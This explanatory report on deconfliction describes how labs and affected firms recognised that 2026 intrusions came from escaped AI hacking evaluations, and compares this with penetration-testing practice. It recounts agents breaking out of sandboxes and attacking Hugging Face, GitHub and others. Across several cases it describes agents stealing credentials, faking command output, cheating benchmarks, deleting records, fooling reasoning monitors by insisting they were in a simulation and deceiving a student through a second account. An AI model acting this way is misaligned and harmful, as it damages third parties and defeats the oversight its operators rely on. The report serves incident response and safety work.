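# Deconfliction for AI tests: how an organisation hit by another lab's agent can quickly learn that the source was a test

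## What deconfliction means and when a test needs it

In July 2026 an intruder broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company shut the intruder out, contacted law enforcement and wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which AI model was behind the attack. Four days after that disclosure, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI told Hugging Face that the attack had probably come from one of OpenAI's own tests.

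Deconfliction closes that gap by checking whether observed activity belongs to a known test or operation, and whose, so that nobody mistakes it for something else. Armed forces and security testers do this routinely. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024), for instance, requires its cyber red teams, which attack the department's own networks to find weaknesses, to report their activities so that defenders can distinguish them "from real-world adversarial activities". AI labs faced the problem publicly in 2026. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta also said that models under test had hacked real systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

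Deconfliction is narrower than *attribution*, which means establishing who is behind an attack. An investigator attributing an attack starts without a fixed list of suspects and may never finish. Deconfliction means asking a limited number of parties "is this yours?" when they hold the records that answer the question. It can therefore take hours where attribution takes months, but it fails when nobody knows which parties to ask.

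### Tests, sandboxes and the parties involved

An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can or will do, and the evaluations that matter here mostly test hacking ability. The model takes part as an *agent*, acting over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. One common format is the *capture-the-flag exercise*, in which the organisers hide a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine, and the player has to break in and fetch it. Anthropic leaves the method open, as it explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Labs also switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure the most a model can do. If the agent's activity reaches systems outside the test, it is therefore real hacking, and a defender who sees it has no reason to suspect a test.

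The agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the lab's other systems and the public internet. But agents need software packages and sometimes web pages, so many test environments have at least one *egress point*, where traffic leaves for the internet.

The *source organisation* is the lab or evaluator whose test produced the activity. An *evaluator* is a company or institute that tests models for a lab or a government, and its involvement can make it unclear whom to call. Anthropic's models reached the internet from environments that the evaluator Irregular had built, and neither company knew the environments were connected to it. The *affected organisation* is the outside party whose systems or people the activity reached.

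A test needs deconfliction whenever its traffic can reach someone who does not know about it. An unannounced security test meets that condition by design. An evaluation in a sealed sandbox does not, but a lab can be wrong about whether its sandbox is sealed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have prepared for deconfliction on this criterion, because both believed their tests were contained. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, although they did. OpenAI's environment offered no direct internet access, but its agents found a way out through a previously unknown flaw in the internal service that supplied their software packages.

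It is safer to decide whether a test needs deconfliction by what the agent is trying to do than by what the sandbox is supposed to prevent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, counts it as cheating when a model takes an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reported that every model the institute tested on hacking tasks tried this at least sometimes, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These figures do not measure how often tests escape, since an agent can cheat without leaving the sandbox. But they suggest that an agent told to break into systems will regularly try things nobody intended, so a lab that gives such instructions should have a deconfliction arrangement ready in case one of those attempts gets out of the sandbox.

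### Is it a test, whose is it, and who agreed to it?

A defender who asks "is this a test?" usually wants to know whether the activity is a test, whose test it is, and whether the target's owner authorised it. In ordinary security work the defender gets all three answers together, so treating them as one question does little harm.

A penetration test is, by definition, authorised. A University at Albany (2019) list of red-teaming terms defines it as security testing in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks. Testers are authorised through *rules of engagement*, a written agreement on what they may touch, when, from where, and whom to call if something goes wrong. *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines this document as giving testers authority to act "without the need for additional permissions".

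Somebody on the defending side always knows about the test, even when most of the defenders do not. The few who know are the *control team*, also called a white team or trusted agents. "White team" can also mean the referees between mock attackers and defenders, and NIST's *White Team* lists that meaning first. The referees are more clearly called the *white cell*, the neutral staff who run a military or cyber exercise and can halt it.

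An escaped AI test is still a test and has an identifiable owner, but the organisation it hit never authorised it. Authorisation is the only one of these three matters that the organisation can settle from its own files, so it is natural to settle it first. If nobody in the company has signed rules of engagement, the usual inference is that the intruder must be an attacker. For decades that inference was close to sound, but it is wrong for escaped AI tests, so a lack of authorisation no longer implies that an intrusion is not a test.

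Learning that an intrusion came from a test explains the harm but does not excuse it. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat, because the agent had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to its hacking benchmark. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the postmortem told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* states: "There was no external adversary." These accounts concern motive, but the agents still ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, and the company still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. A lab can authorise an attack on its own systems but not on another organisation's,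 before or after the fact.

### Two routes to recognition

*Time to recognition* is the time from the first unauthorised contact until the affected organisation knows that the source was a test and whose test it was. The organisation can learn this by two routes, each with three stages.

The affected organisation has to detect the intruder, find a contact who might know about it, and have the source match the traces against its own records. Traces that two organisations can compare, such as a network address, hostname, account name or stolen credential, are called *indicators*. The lab or evaluator running the test has to detect that its agent got out, identify whom it hit, and reach them. A *CERT* or *CSIRT*, a team that handles computer security incidents and passes reports between organisations, can help either side find the other.

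Written out:

- affected route = time to detect + time to find a contact + time to match
- source route = time to detect + time to identify the affected organisation + time to reach it
- time to recognition = the shorter of the two sums

If a stage in one route is never completed, the organisation can learn about the test only through the other route. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July 2026 had noticed nothing, so they could learn about it only through the source route. Hugging Face detected the intruder early but had nobody in particular to ask.

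In a hypothetical case, an agent under evaluation escapes a lab's sandbox and gets into a payroll firm's servers.

| Route | Detect | Find the other party | Confirm or reach | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected (payroll firm) | 30 hours | 96 hours | 6 hours | 132 hours |
| Source (lab) | 72 hours | 20 hours | 8 hours | 100 hours |

Time to recognition is 100 hours, because the lab calls before the firm has found anyone to ask. If the firm buys better monitoring and detects intruders in 15 hours, its own route to recognition falls to 117 hours. The lab's call still comes first, so recognition still takes 100 hours, though the monitoring may well limit the damage. If the firm instead has a working contact at the lab, its search for someone to ask falls from 96 hours to 4, and recognition takes 40 hours. The lab could also cut recognition to 40 hours on its own by noticing the escape after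 12 hours.

So effort helps when it shortens the faster route, or when it shortens the slower route enough to make it the faster one. In this example, the firm's largest delay is the search for a contact, which better forensics will not shorten.

The formula treats the routes as separate, but in practice they can combine. If the payroll firm publishes its indicators at hour 60 and the lab notices the escape at hour 72, the lab may find its own addresses in the list within an hour and reach the firm an hour later. Recognition then takes 74 hours, less than either sum. Something similar happened in July 2026. Hugging Face had already gone public about its break-in when OpenAI's investigators contacted it to replace some of its credentials, which they had found among their agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response.

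### What speed buys

Knowing that an attack comes from a test helps most directly with containment. A company that believes it faces a criminal can only defend its own systems by blocking and evicting the intruder, rebuilding, and waiting for the next attempt. If the source is a test, its owner can end the attack by stopping the runs and closing the egress point. OpenAI began doing so within a day of its alert on 19 July. By then the intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for nearly a week, so the shutdown came too late to help that company, but agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure on the day of the alert.

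An affected organisation has to infer from its own logs which credentials an intruder took. Hugging Face could not be certain, so it began a broad replacement of its secrets as a precaution. OpenAI's agents had shared a stolen Hugging Face credential on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network, which Hugging Face could not see. The source of an intrusion can check its own logs and, if they are complete, give the affected organisation a list of the credentials it needs to replace.

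Learning quickly that the source was a test also spares investigators a search for a criminal. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and considered whether the attacker was using a commercial model tricked into bypassing its safeguards or an open-weight model that had none, but neither explanation was right. The FBI had the case well before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, according to a Reuters report carried by CTech. Investigators who do not know that the source could be a test will keep looking for a culprit, and may find a plausible but wrong one.

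Often only the source can see who else was affected. In an update a week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and said it was notifying the services' owners. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, including one at a security company, which lost credentials as a result. No single affected organisation could have identified all the others.

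### Two opposite errors

Penetration testers worry most visibly about defenders treating a test as an attack. Expel's *6 things to do before you bring in a red team* (2020), a security vendor's advice to its customers, gives the example of defenders who mistake testers for criminals and nearly take down a shop's payment system on a busy holiday weekend. They avoid doing so because they have a direct line to the testers. When an AI agent has escaped its test, some of the alarm is justified because the intrusion is real, but defenders waste effort when they act on a wrong theory of who did it.

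The opposite error is treating an attack as a test. A defender notices something odd, remembers that a test is running this week, and returns to other work while a real intruder carries on. Every deconfliction scheme makes this error somewhat more likely, because it gives defenders a new innocent explanation, and attackers can learn to imitate a test.

OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on 27 June 2026, even though they had identified the source correctly. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and get into the network, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. Because they knew it was a test and whose it was, they seem not to have asked whether anyone had authorised the agents to do this. The agents had taken administrator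 rights over the service on 26 June, and they kept control of it until it collapsed under their traffic on 4 July. The later break-in at Hugging Face used a different flaw, so halting the run in June might not have prevented it.

Mistaking a test for an attack wastes days and may shut down a healthy system, whereas mistaking an attack for a test leaves an intruder inside with nobody watching. An organisation that has not agreed to any test should therefore start by shutting the intruder out, whoever sent it, and ask whose it is at the same time.

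## How long it took to trace the AI test incidents of 2026

Hugging Face took about nine days from the initial break-in to learn whose agents were responsible. That was fairly quick among the AI test incidents of 2026. A January break-in by one of Anthropic's models came to light only in August. In most of these cases, the longest delay came before anyone got in touch, because the organisation running the test did not notice that its agent had got out.

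### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Published start dates for this attack range from 7 to 11 July because they mark different events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) covers 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI set for an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. The agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier quotes, begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July because it includes the agents' actions on a *launchpad*. This was a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and the agents took it over and worked from there. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) place 28% of the actions that Hugging Face recovered on 9 and 10 July.

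According to OpenAI, the agents first obtained internal data, including credentials, from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026) reproduces the company's statement that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, which fits these times. The nine days are counted from 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's own systems.

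| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents get in | Unaware |
| About 13 July | Detects the intruder and shuts it out | Unaware |
| 16 July | Discloses the break-in, source unknown, and has told law enforcement | Unaware that its agents did it |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI as a customer | Asks whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | Still has no source | Gets an alert at 12:03 UTC and starts stopping the runs at 17:37 |
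| 20 July | Compares its findings with OpenAI's | Finds Hugging Face credentials and calls |
| 21 July | Source publicly known | Announces its involvement |

Hugging Face responded quickly. The break-in ran over a weekend, and on Thursday 16 July the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so detection took about two days. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend delayed detection. After detection, its own AI agents worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours.

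But the trail from Hugging Face's servers led to another victim. The agents had run the whole campaign from the launchpad, so the machine that Hugging Face could see attacking it belonged to an uninvolved Modal customer. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launchpad while stopping the intrusion, but it still had no list of organisations that might have been running such a test.

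On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on its own initiative, as a worried customer. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates this contact to 16 July, but OpenAI's later written report gives the 17th. Either way, the two companies were talking at least three days before they knew that they were investigating the same incident. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had by then found the trace that pointed most directly to OpenAI. If it had, and if either company had suggested comparing findings, they could have recognised the connection on 17 July, two days before agents inside OpenAI's own network read 956 secrets from the company's cloud credential store.

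Three traces connected the cases on 20 July. The two stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced came from an account that the agents used at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. This made a common source possible but not certain, since two thieves can hold the same credential. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory package service. The hostname was the best evidence of the three because it points to OpenAI unless somebody planted it, whereas anyone with a leaked password can use the account it opens.

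The match came at most a day and a half after the alert on 19 July. OpenAI had taken more than eight days to get to that alert, which concerned agents attacking its own network. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed the traffic to Hugging Face. The match was partly luck, because when OpenAI called about the credentials, it did not yet suspect that it had found the source of a known break-in.

Other affected parties waited longer. The agents began using the Organization 1 account on 9 July, and on 28 July OpenAI was still notifying the owners of the services involved.

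METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the improvised message board during the week in question, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The scale of this activity makes the slow detection harder to understand. The investigators did not examine why OpenAI took so long to notice, because their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and its own investigation.

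The investigators did check whether the agents had tampered with the evidence, because a source organisation can only match traces against records it can trust. Agents had faked the output of a command in more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (logs of what an agent wrote and did). Greenblatt reports that all the fakes they saw were obvious trial runs, and that no agent managed to alter the original records behind the transcripts. OpenAI's logs were therefore reliable enough for matching in July, though a more capable group of agents might leave less reliable ones.

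### Signals that OpenAI had before July

On 26 May, during unrelated work, OpenAI's agents found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. They misused the tokens to create a repository on the platform and run a small relay there, through which they could reach other websites. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July break-in, and did not publish the episode until its August report. The match on 20 July came 55 days after the May incident and concerned a different intrusion.

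OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed in late May an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. If the team had traced those connections, it might have found the borrowed accounts and had a reason to call Hugging Face six weeks before the break-in.

The clearest signal was the scanning. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. The evaluation used ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the later attack. The responders had spotted the message board by then.

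Artifactory went down late on 4 July. The next day, another team of responders found an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that could run commands. They took the service offline, removed the shared credential that the agents had exploited and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. But the people leading this response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had identified it eight days earlier. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

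None of this can have directly lengthened the nine days, since Hugging Face's systems were untouched until 11 July, but it did affect how closely OpenAI was watching. If OpenAI had compared its observations from May, June and early July, it would have known that its agents kept looking for ways out through Artifactory and kept telling each other about them. It could then have restarted the evaluations with someone checking Artifactory's outgoing requests. The agents got out through a different flaw in July, but their requests to Hugging Face still went through Artifactory. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

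### Anthropic's old incidents

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, Anthropic started reviewing transcripts of its hacking evaluations on Thursday 23 July and stopped all such evaluations the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On Monday 27 July it sent notices to the three affected organisations and to Irregular, the evaluator whose environments were involved. Three days later it had still not managed to reach one of the three organisations.

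An incident from April had therefore gone undetected for at least 85 days, and sending the notice took three more. This second delay matters little by comparison, and the weekend probably accounts for much of it.

The incidents were hard for the people running the tests to spot. They involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Irregular, the evaluator, adds in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the problems usually began late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools are of little use. A hacking evaluation consists largely of attacks, so a tool that flags suspicious behaviour will flag nearly everything the agent is supposed to do, which makes the one attack on a real company hard to pick out among thousands on fictional ones.

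In one of the three incidents, an outside party responded at the time. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, automatically removed the malicious package about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded it. The removal protected later users but did not lead anyone to the lab. The security company that lost credentials through the package had to wait for the lab to find its own mistake.

In September Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. Anthropic's July review missed the incident, and the company found it in August while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. Muncaster (2026) reported the disclosure on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

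Anthropic's July search missed the incident because it covered only transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick these out, and the selection left out some transcripts with internet access. The search relied on a belief similar to the one that had started the problem, a wrong belief about which environments were connected.

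Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Anyone looking for escaped tests would do better to start from network traces than from a list of environments that are supposed to have internet access.

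Traces are also more reliable than the agent's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they were misled by the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic had also accepted the models' account in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, against considerable evidence.

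An early notice to an affected organisation can therefore correctly identify whose test it was but get much else wrong. The September assessment also mentions that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked. In July, Anthropic had described stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of data.

### One faulty test and several labs

Anthropic's notice to Irregular on 27 July soon led to disclosures by other labs. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from Irregular's tests, and OpenAI (2026) made this public on 4 August. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August, and in it the US senator questioned whether Meta could detect such behaviour in real time. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the model, reportedly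 Muse Spark 1.1, broke into the systems of a company that Meta did not name and altered them.

Irregular says these disclosures concern the same underlying issue. In one of its test scenarios, the model had to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real internet domain. Irregular had checked the name when it built the scenario but had not found the domain. The environment had internet access by mistake, and in a few runs models from different labs targeted the real site.

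So the labs' announcements should not all be counted as separate failures. But the site's owner was apparently attacked several times, by models from different companies. When an owner in this position asks whose test it was, the answer may include more than one lab, and a lab that checks only its own records will miss the others. Only Irregular was in a position to see all the runs. It says it made sure the affected parties were notified, but gives no dates.

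OpenAI learned about a break-in by its own model from a contractor, which had been working through the problem with a competitor. If the site's owner had suspected OpenAI and called on 28 July, OpenAI would probably have said, in good faith, that it knew nothing about a break-in. When an evaluator runs the test and keeps the logs, a lab's denial is weak evidence that its model wasn't involved.

We don't know how long it took to recognise these incidents as tests, because neither OpenAI nor Meta has said when the break-ins happened. Detection was probably the slow step here too, because the faulty environment had already produced an incident in Anthropic's tests months earlier, and Irregular did not know about the internet access until the July review.

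### The student and the Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took days to notice what its agents had done and longer to tell people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

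In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces AISI's timeline of the run, which lasted 34.5 hours. An outsider issued a public warning while the agent was still active.

The outsider was Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how he spotted the malicious code and told the project's maintainer. The agent argued with him and used a second account it controlled to support its side. Demir began to doubt himself. He ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly gained access to, and checked it with Claude's help. This confirmed that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the change.

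iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle* says that Demir learned only later that he had been dealing with an AI agent, and that a government institute was testing it. GitHub had also suspended an account that an agent was using, and the agent appealed against the suspension. A student, a maintainer and a large platform had each noticed something wrong and treated it as ordinary abuse. AISI could have matched the account names they had against its records in minutes, but they had no reason to suspect that it was involved.

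AISI detected the activity on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself, so it might have taken longer to notice an agent that used only ordinary connections. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes of the alert, found the malicious proposal and shut down every run within an hour.

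Shutting down the runs did not remove what the agents had left behind. The proposed change stayed open until the maintainer closed it, according to Digital Health Insights, and the agent had stopped arguing only when it used up its allowance of text. GitHub worked with AISI to remove other leftovers and helped notify the users involved. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert, and published its report the next day. AISI contacted GitHub before publishing but has not said on which day.

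Some of that week went into reviewing all 122 runs, and a first message that names the wrong people would do harm. But AISI had found the malicious proposal almost immediately, and its page showed who it had been sent to. Without investigating further, AISI could have sent the maintainer a two-line message on 28 July saying that the account belonged to a test and that details would follow.

### Which step took longest

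The table applies the two-route formula to each case. Where a company has published only a month or a deadline, the figure is a minimum or a maximum.

| Incident | Affected organisation's route | Source's route | Time to recognition | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Detected in about 2 days; found nobody to ask | 8.3 days to detect; up to 1.5 days to identify and reach | About 9 days | Detection by OpenAI |
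| Anthropic's three incidents, from April on | Two organisations detected nothing; third unknown | At least 85 days to detect the earliest; 3 days to identify and reach two organisations | At least 88 days for the earliest | Detection by Anthropic |
| Anthropic's January incident | No detection reported | At least 182 days to detect; notices sent by September | At least 6 months | Detection by Anthropic |
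| AISI's agents on GitHub | Detected in under 35 hours; had nobody to ask | 2 to 3.5 days to detect; up to 7 days to identify and reach | Up to 10 days | Probably reaching the people affected |
| OpenAI's model in Irregular's test | No detection reported | Break-in undated; notices sent by 4 August | Unknown | Probably detection by Irregular |
| Meta's model in Irregular's test | No detection reported | Break-in undated; notices undated | Unknown | Probably detection by Irregular |
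| Kimi K3 in Frontier Security's test | Nobody affected | Not needed | Does not apply | None |

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is in the table only because news reports grouped it with the others. The model only went online and found the answers on GitHub, as Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports, and it hacked nobody. Frontier Security, the firm that ran the test, claims that the model escaped, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). Callahan's *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* reports that Frontier Security blames the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI, which developed the test environment, blames how the firm configured it.

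Recognising the model behind an intrusion may not reveal who ran the test. Kimi K3, the model in this case, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. If it had broken into a company, the company might have recognised the model and called its developer, Moonshot. But Moonshot did not run the test, and Frontier Security had the records.

In every case with usable dates, recognition came through the source's route. No affected organisation found the source by asking around. The affected side's route could still be useful. Hugging Face found its intruder after about two days, so a service that could identify the agents' owner within another day would have cut the time to recognition from nine days to about three. Demir and GitHub would have learned the source a week or more sooner. Such a service would not have helped the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, because those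 that Anthropic reached had not noticed an intrusion.

Publicity did more to speed up detection than any monitoring tool. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic's review, which uncovered incidents going back to April and then January. Anthropic's findings went to Irregular, and Irregular's findings went to OpenAI. Of the incidents after Hugging Face, only AISI's was found through an alarm of its own. When a lab keeps an escape quiet, both its own victims and other labs' victims therefore take longer to recognise what happened to them.

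The true delays are probably longer than the table suggests. It includes only incidents that a source organisation found and disclosed, and the easiest ones to find are likely to be found first. After its July incident, AISI began scanning about 40,000 earlier runs for cases it might have missed, and Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents. An organisation whose systems an agent entered last winter without doing much damage may still not know about it.

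## How penetration testers let defenders check whether an attack is a test

The organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 had nobody to ask whether the attack was a test. When a company hires penetration testers, the two sides agree beforehand on who can answer that question and which records that person will check.

### What testers and their client agree on

NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* covers nearly all the parts of deconfliction, starting with written authorisation. At least the test team's leader and the organisation's senior management sign rules of engagement, which permit acts the organisation normally forbids, such as breaking into its servers. Testers who enter buildings also carry a signed form with contact details to show guards or police who stop them.

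The scope list identifies the systems the testers may attack, usually by network address. An exclusion list covers systems they must leave alone, such as a payroll database the business cannot do without. If some of the systems are on someone else's network, the network's owner usually has to consent in writing too.

The plan also lists the internet addresses of the machines the testers will use, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack. If the test does not need to surprise anyone, administrators can avoid false alarms by setting their monitoring to ignore those addresses, but anyone who takes over one of the testers' machines can then get in undetected. An old list is also risky, since a rented address may pass to a stranger after the test. The DoD has its organisations destroy such lists after each red-team operation. The stated purpose is to reset the network for the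 next exercise, but the rule also stops anyone from relying on outdated addresses.

Activity outside the agreed working hours is suspect even when it comes from a listed address. Within those hours, the testers keep an activity log. NIST says each entry should give at least the date and time, the tester's name, the addresses of the testing machine and the target, the tool, the command and any comments. Software that records keystrokes can capture most of this automatically, though it misses mouse clicks. The log also protects the testers, because clients sometimes blame them for breaking things they never touched.

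The emergency contacts are a main contact at the client, the client's security operations centre, and a primary and an alternate contact for the testers. A stop word is a phrase that tells the testers to halt immediately. Who may use the phrase and when matters more than its wording, so NIST's template for rules of engagement includes criteria for halting and a procedure for resuming. If a real intruder appears during a test, NIST recommends that the testers leave the affected systems alone while the organisation responds. This also makes the intruder easier to follow, because the testers stop adding their own traces.

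### How a covert test stays answerable

An organisation that wants to know whether its staff would notice a real attack cannot warn them about the test, but it needs someone who can tell them to stand down before they call the police. NIST suggests a trusted third party who mediates between testers, management and security staff, and makes sure nobody launches a full response without first checking whether the activity comes from the test.

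The European Central Bank (ECB) has worked this out in more detail in TIBER-EU, its framework for realistic test attacks on banks and other financial firms. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that firms use it voluntarily or for tests that EU law requires. The Bank of England runs a comparable scheme called CBEST.

In a TIBER-EU test, only the control team at the firm knows that the attack is a test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping this team as small as possible. The team normally includes a senior executive, and its lead must have the authority to take full control of the test. If the firm improperly tells its defenders about the test, the authority overseeing it may refuse to certify the test. The ECB estimates that the lead spends 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the attack phase, which lasts 14 to 15 weeks.

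Before the attack starts, the testers give the control team whatever they already know of the domain names, email addresses, file fingerprints and other infrastructure they will use. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), this lets the control team tell the test from a real attack. The control team may have to avoid visiting the testers' domains, because a visit from inside the firm could alert the defenders.

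The defenders treat whatever they find as a real attack and escalate it. Control team members are usually not defenders, so they have to arrange a way to learn what the defenders are doing. The control team lets the response run until it threatens to harm the business or draw in outsiders who should not be involved. The ECB gives three examples: defenders shut down critical servers, report the incident to the firm's supervisor, or file a police report. The control team lead then pauses the test and resolves the problem, disclosing as little as possible so that the test can continue.

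A defender in a covert test therefore seldom has to ask whether an attack is a test. They report the incident as usual, and the report reaches someone in the organisation who knows about the test and recognises it at once. Most other staff may not hear about it for weeks.

A large organisation needs someone to keep track of simultaneous tests. The DoD places trusted agents in each part of its network that a red team affects. These agents sign non-disclosure agreements and need authorisation to reveal the team's addresses, hostnames or usernames, or when an operation starts and ends. US Cyber Command tracks red teams across the department and deconflicts them where needed, which helps when defenders in one part of the military encounter a team working for another part.

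### A deconfliction query, step by step

Suppose an insurer is undergoing a covert test. At 02:14 a night-shift analyst who doesn't know about the test gets an alert that someone has guessed an administrator's password on a mail server. The analyst locks the account, records the time, the source address, the target and what the intruder did, and reports an incident. The duty manager passes serious incidents to the chief information officer, who is on the control team.

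To check a reported attack, the control team first converts all times to the same time zone, since an alert in local time and a log in UTC can show the same event hours apart. It then looks for the source address on the testers' list and checks whether the attack happened during the agreed hours. Finally, it searches the testers' log for an entry with the same target and technique, and phones the testers if the log is not up to date.

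| Alert | Source address | Testers' log | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14, password guessed on a mail server | On the list | Entry at 02:13 for the same server and method | Ours |
| 03:05, customer files copied from a database | Not on the list | No entry, and every tester denies it | Not ours |
| 03:40, new administrator account on a file server | On the list | No entry, and one tester is not answering the phone | Unknown |

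If the testers say the activity is theirs, the control team usually says nothing and lets the analyst carry on, because it is also testing the response. If the activity isn't theirs, the testers withdraw from the affected systems and the firm deals with a real attack. The account created at 03:40 probably belongs to a tester who forgot to record it, but an intruder may have taken over one of the testers' machines, so the firm should treat it as an attack until someone can explain it.

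One good log entry is enough for the control team to answer "ours", but "not ours" is reliable only if the log is nearly complete. Suppose that testers cause 800 of every 1,000 alerts during a test and log 95% of what they do. Their log will then have no entry for 40 of their own alerts or for the 200 that someone else caused. If the control team answers "not ours" whenever it finds no entry, it will be wrong in 40 cases out of 240, or one in six. If the testers log 99.9% of their actions, it will be wrong in about one case in 250. When the log is incomplete, "unknown" is therefore a more accurate answer than "not ours" for an alert with no entry.

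### The Democrats' phishing test of 2018

In August 2018, software from the security company Lookout detected a fake login page for VoteBuilder, the US Democratic Party's voter database, as soon as the page went live and before anyone could use it, according to Gizmodo's *DNC now says hacking attempt was just a phishing test*. The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the party nationally, alerted the FBI on Tuesday 21 August (The Washington Times, 2018). Russian hackers had broken into the DNC two years earlier, and the committee feared another attempt.

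On Wednesday morning the DNC's chief security officer, Bob Lord, informed the state parties. The DNC also locked voter-file accounts across the country, which disrupted some canvassing and phone banking 11 weeks before the midterm elections, according to Vice's *Democrats scared the shit out of themselves*.

*DNC now says earlier attempt to hack voter database an unauthorized phishing* (Good, 2018) reports that the DNC withdrew its claim late that night. It now believed that a third party had built the page to test whether people would give away their passwords, but Sophos (2018) noted at the time that the DNC did not yet know who had done it. By Thursday the DNC had learned that the Michigan Democratic Party had asked volunteer hackers to run the test and had not told the DNC. SecurityWeek quotes Lord as saying that neither the DNC, VoteBuilder nor any of the party's vendors had authorised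 it.

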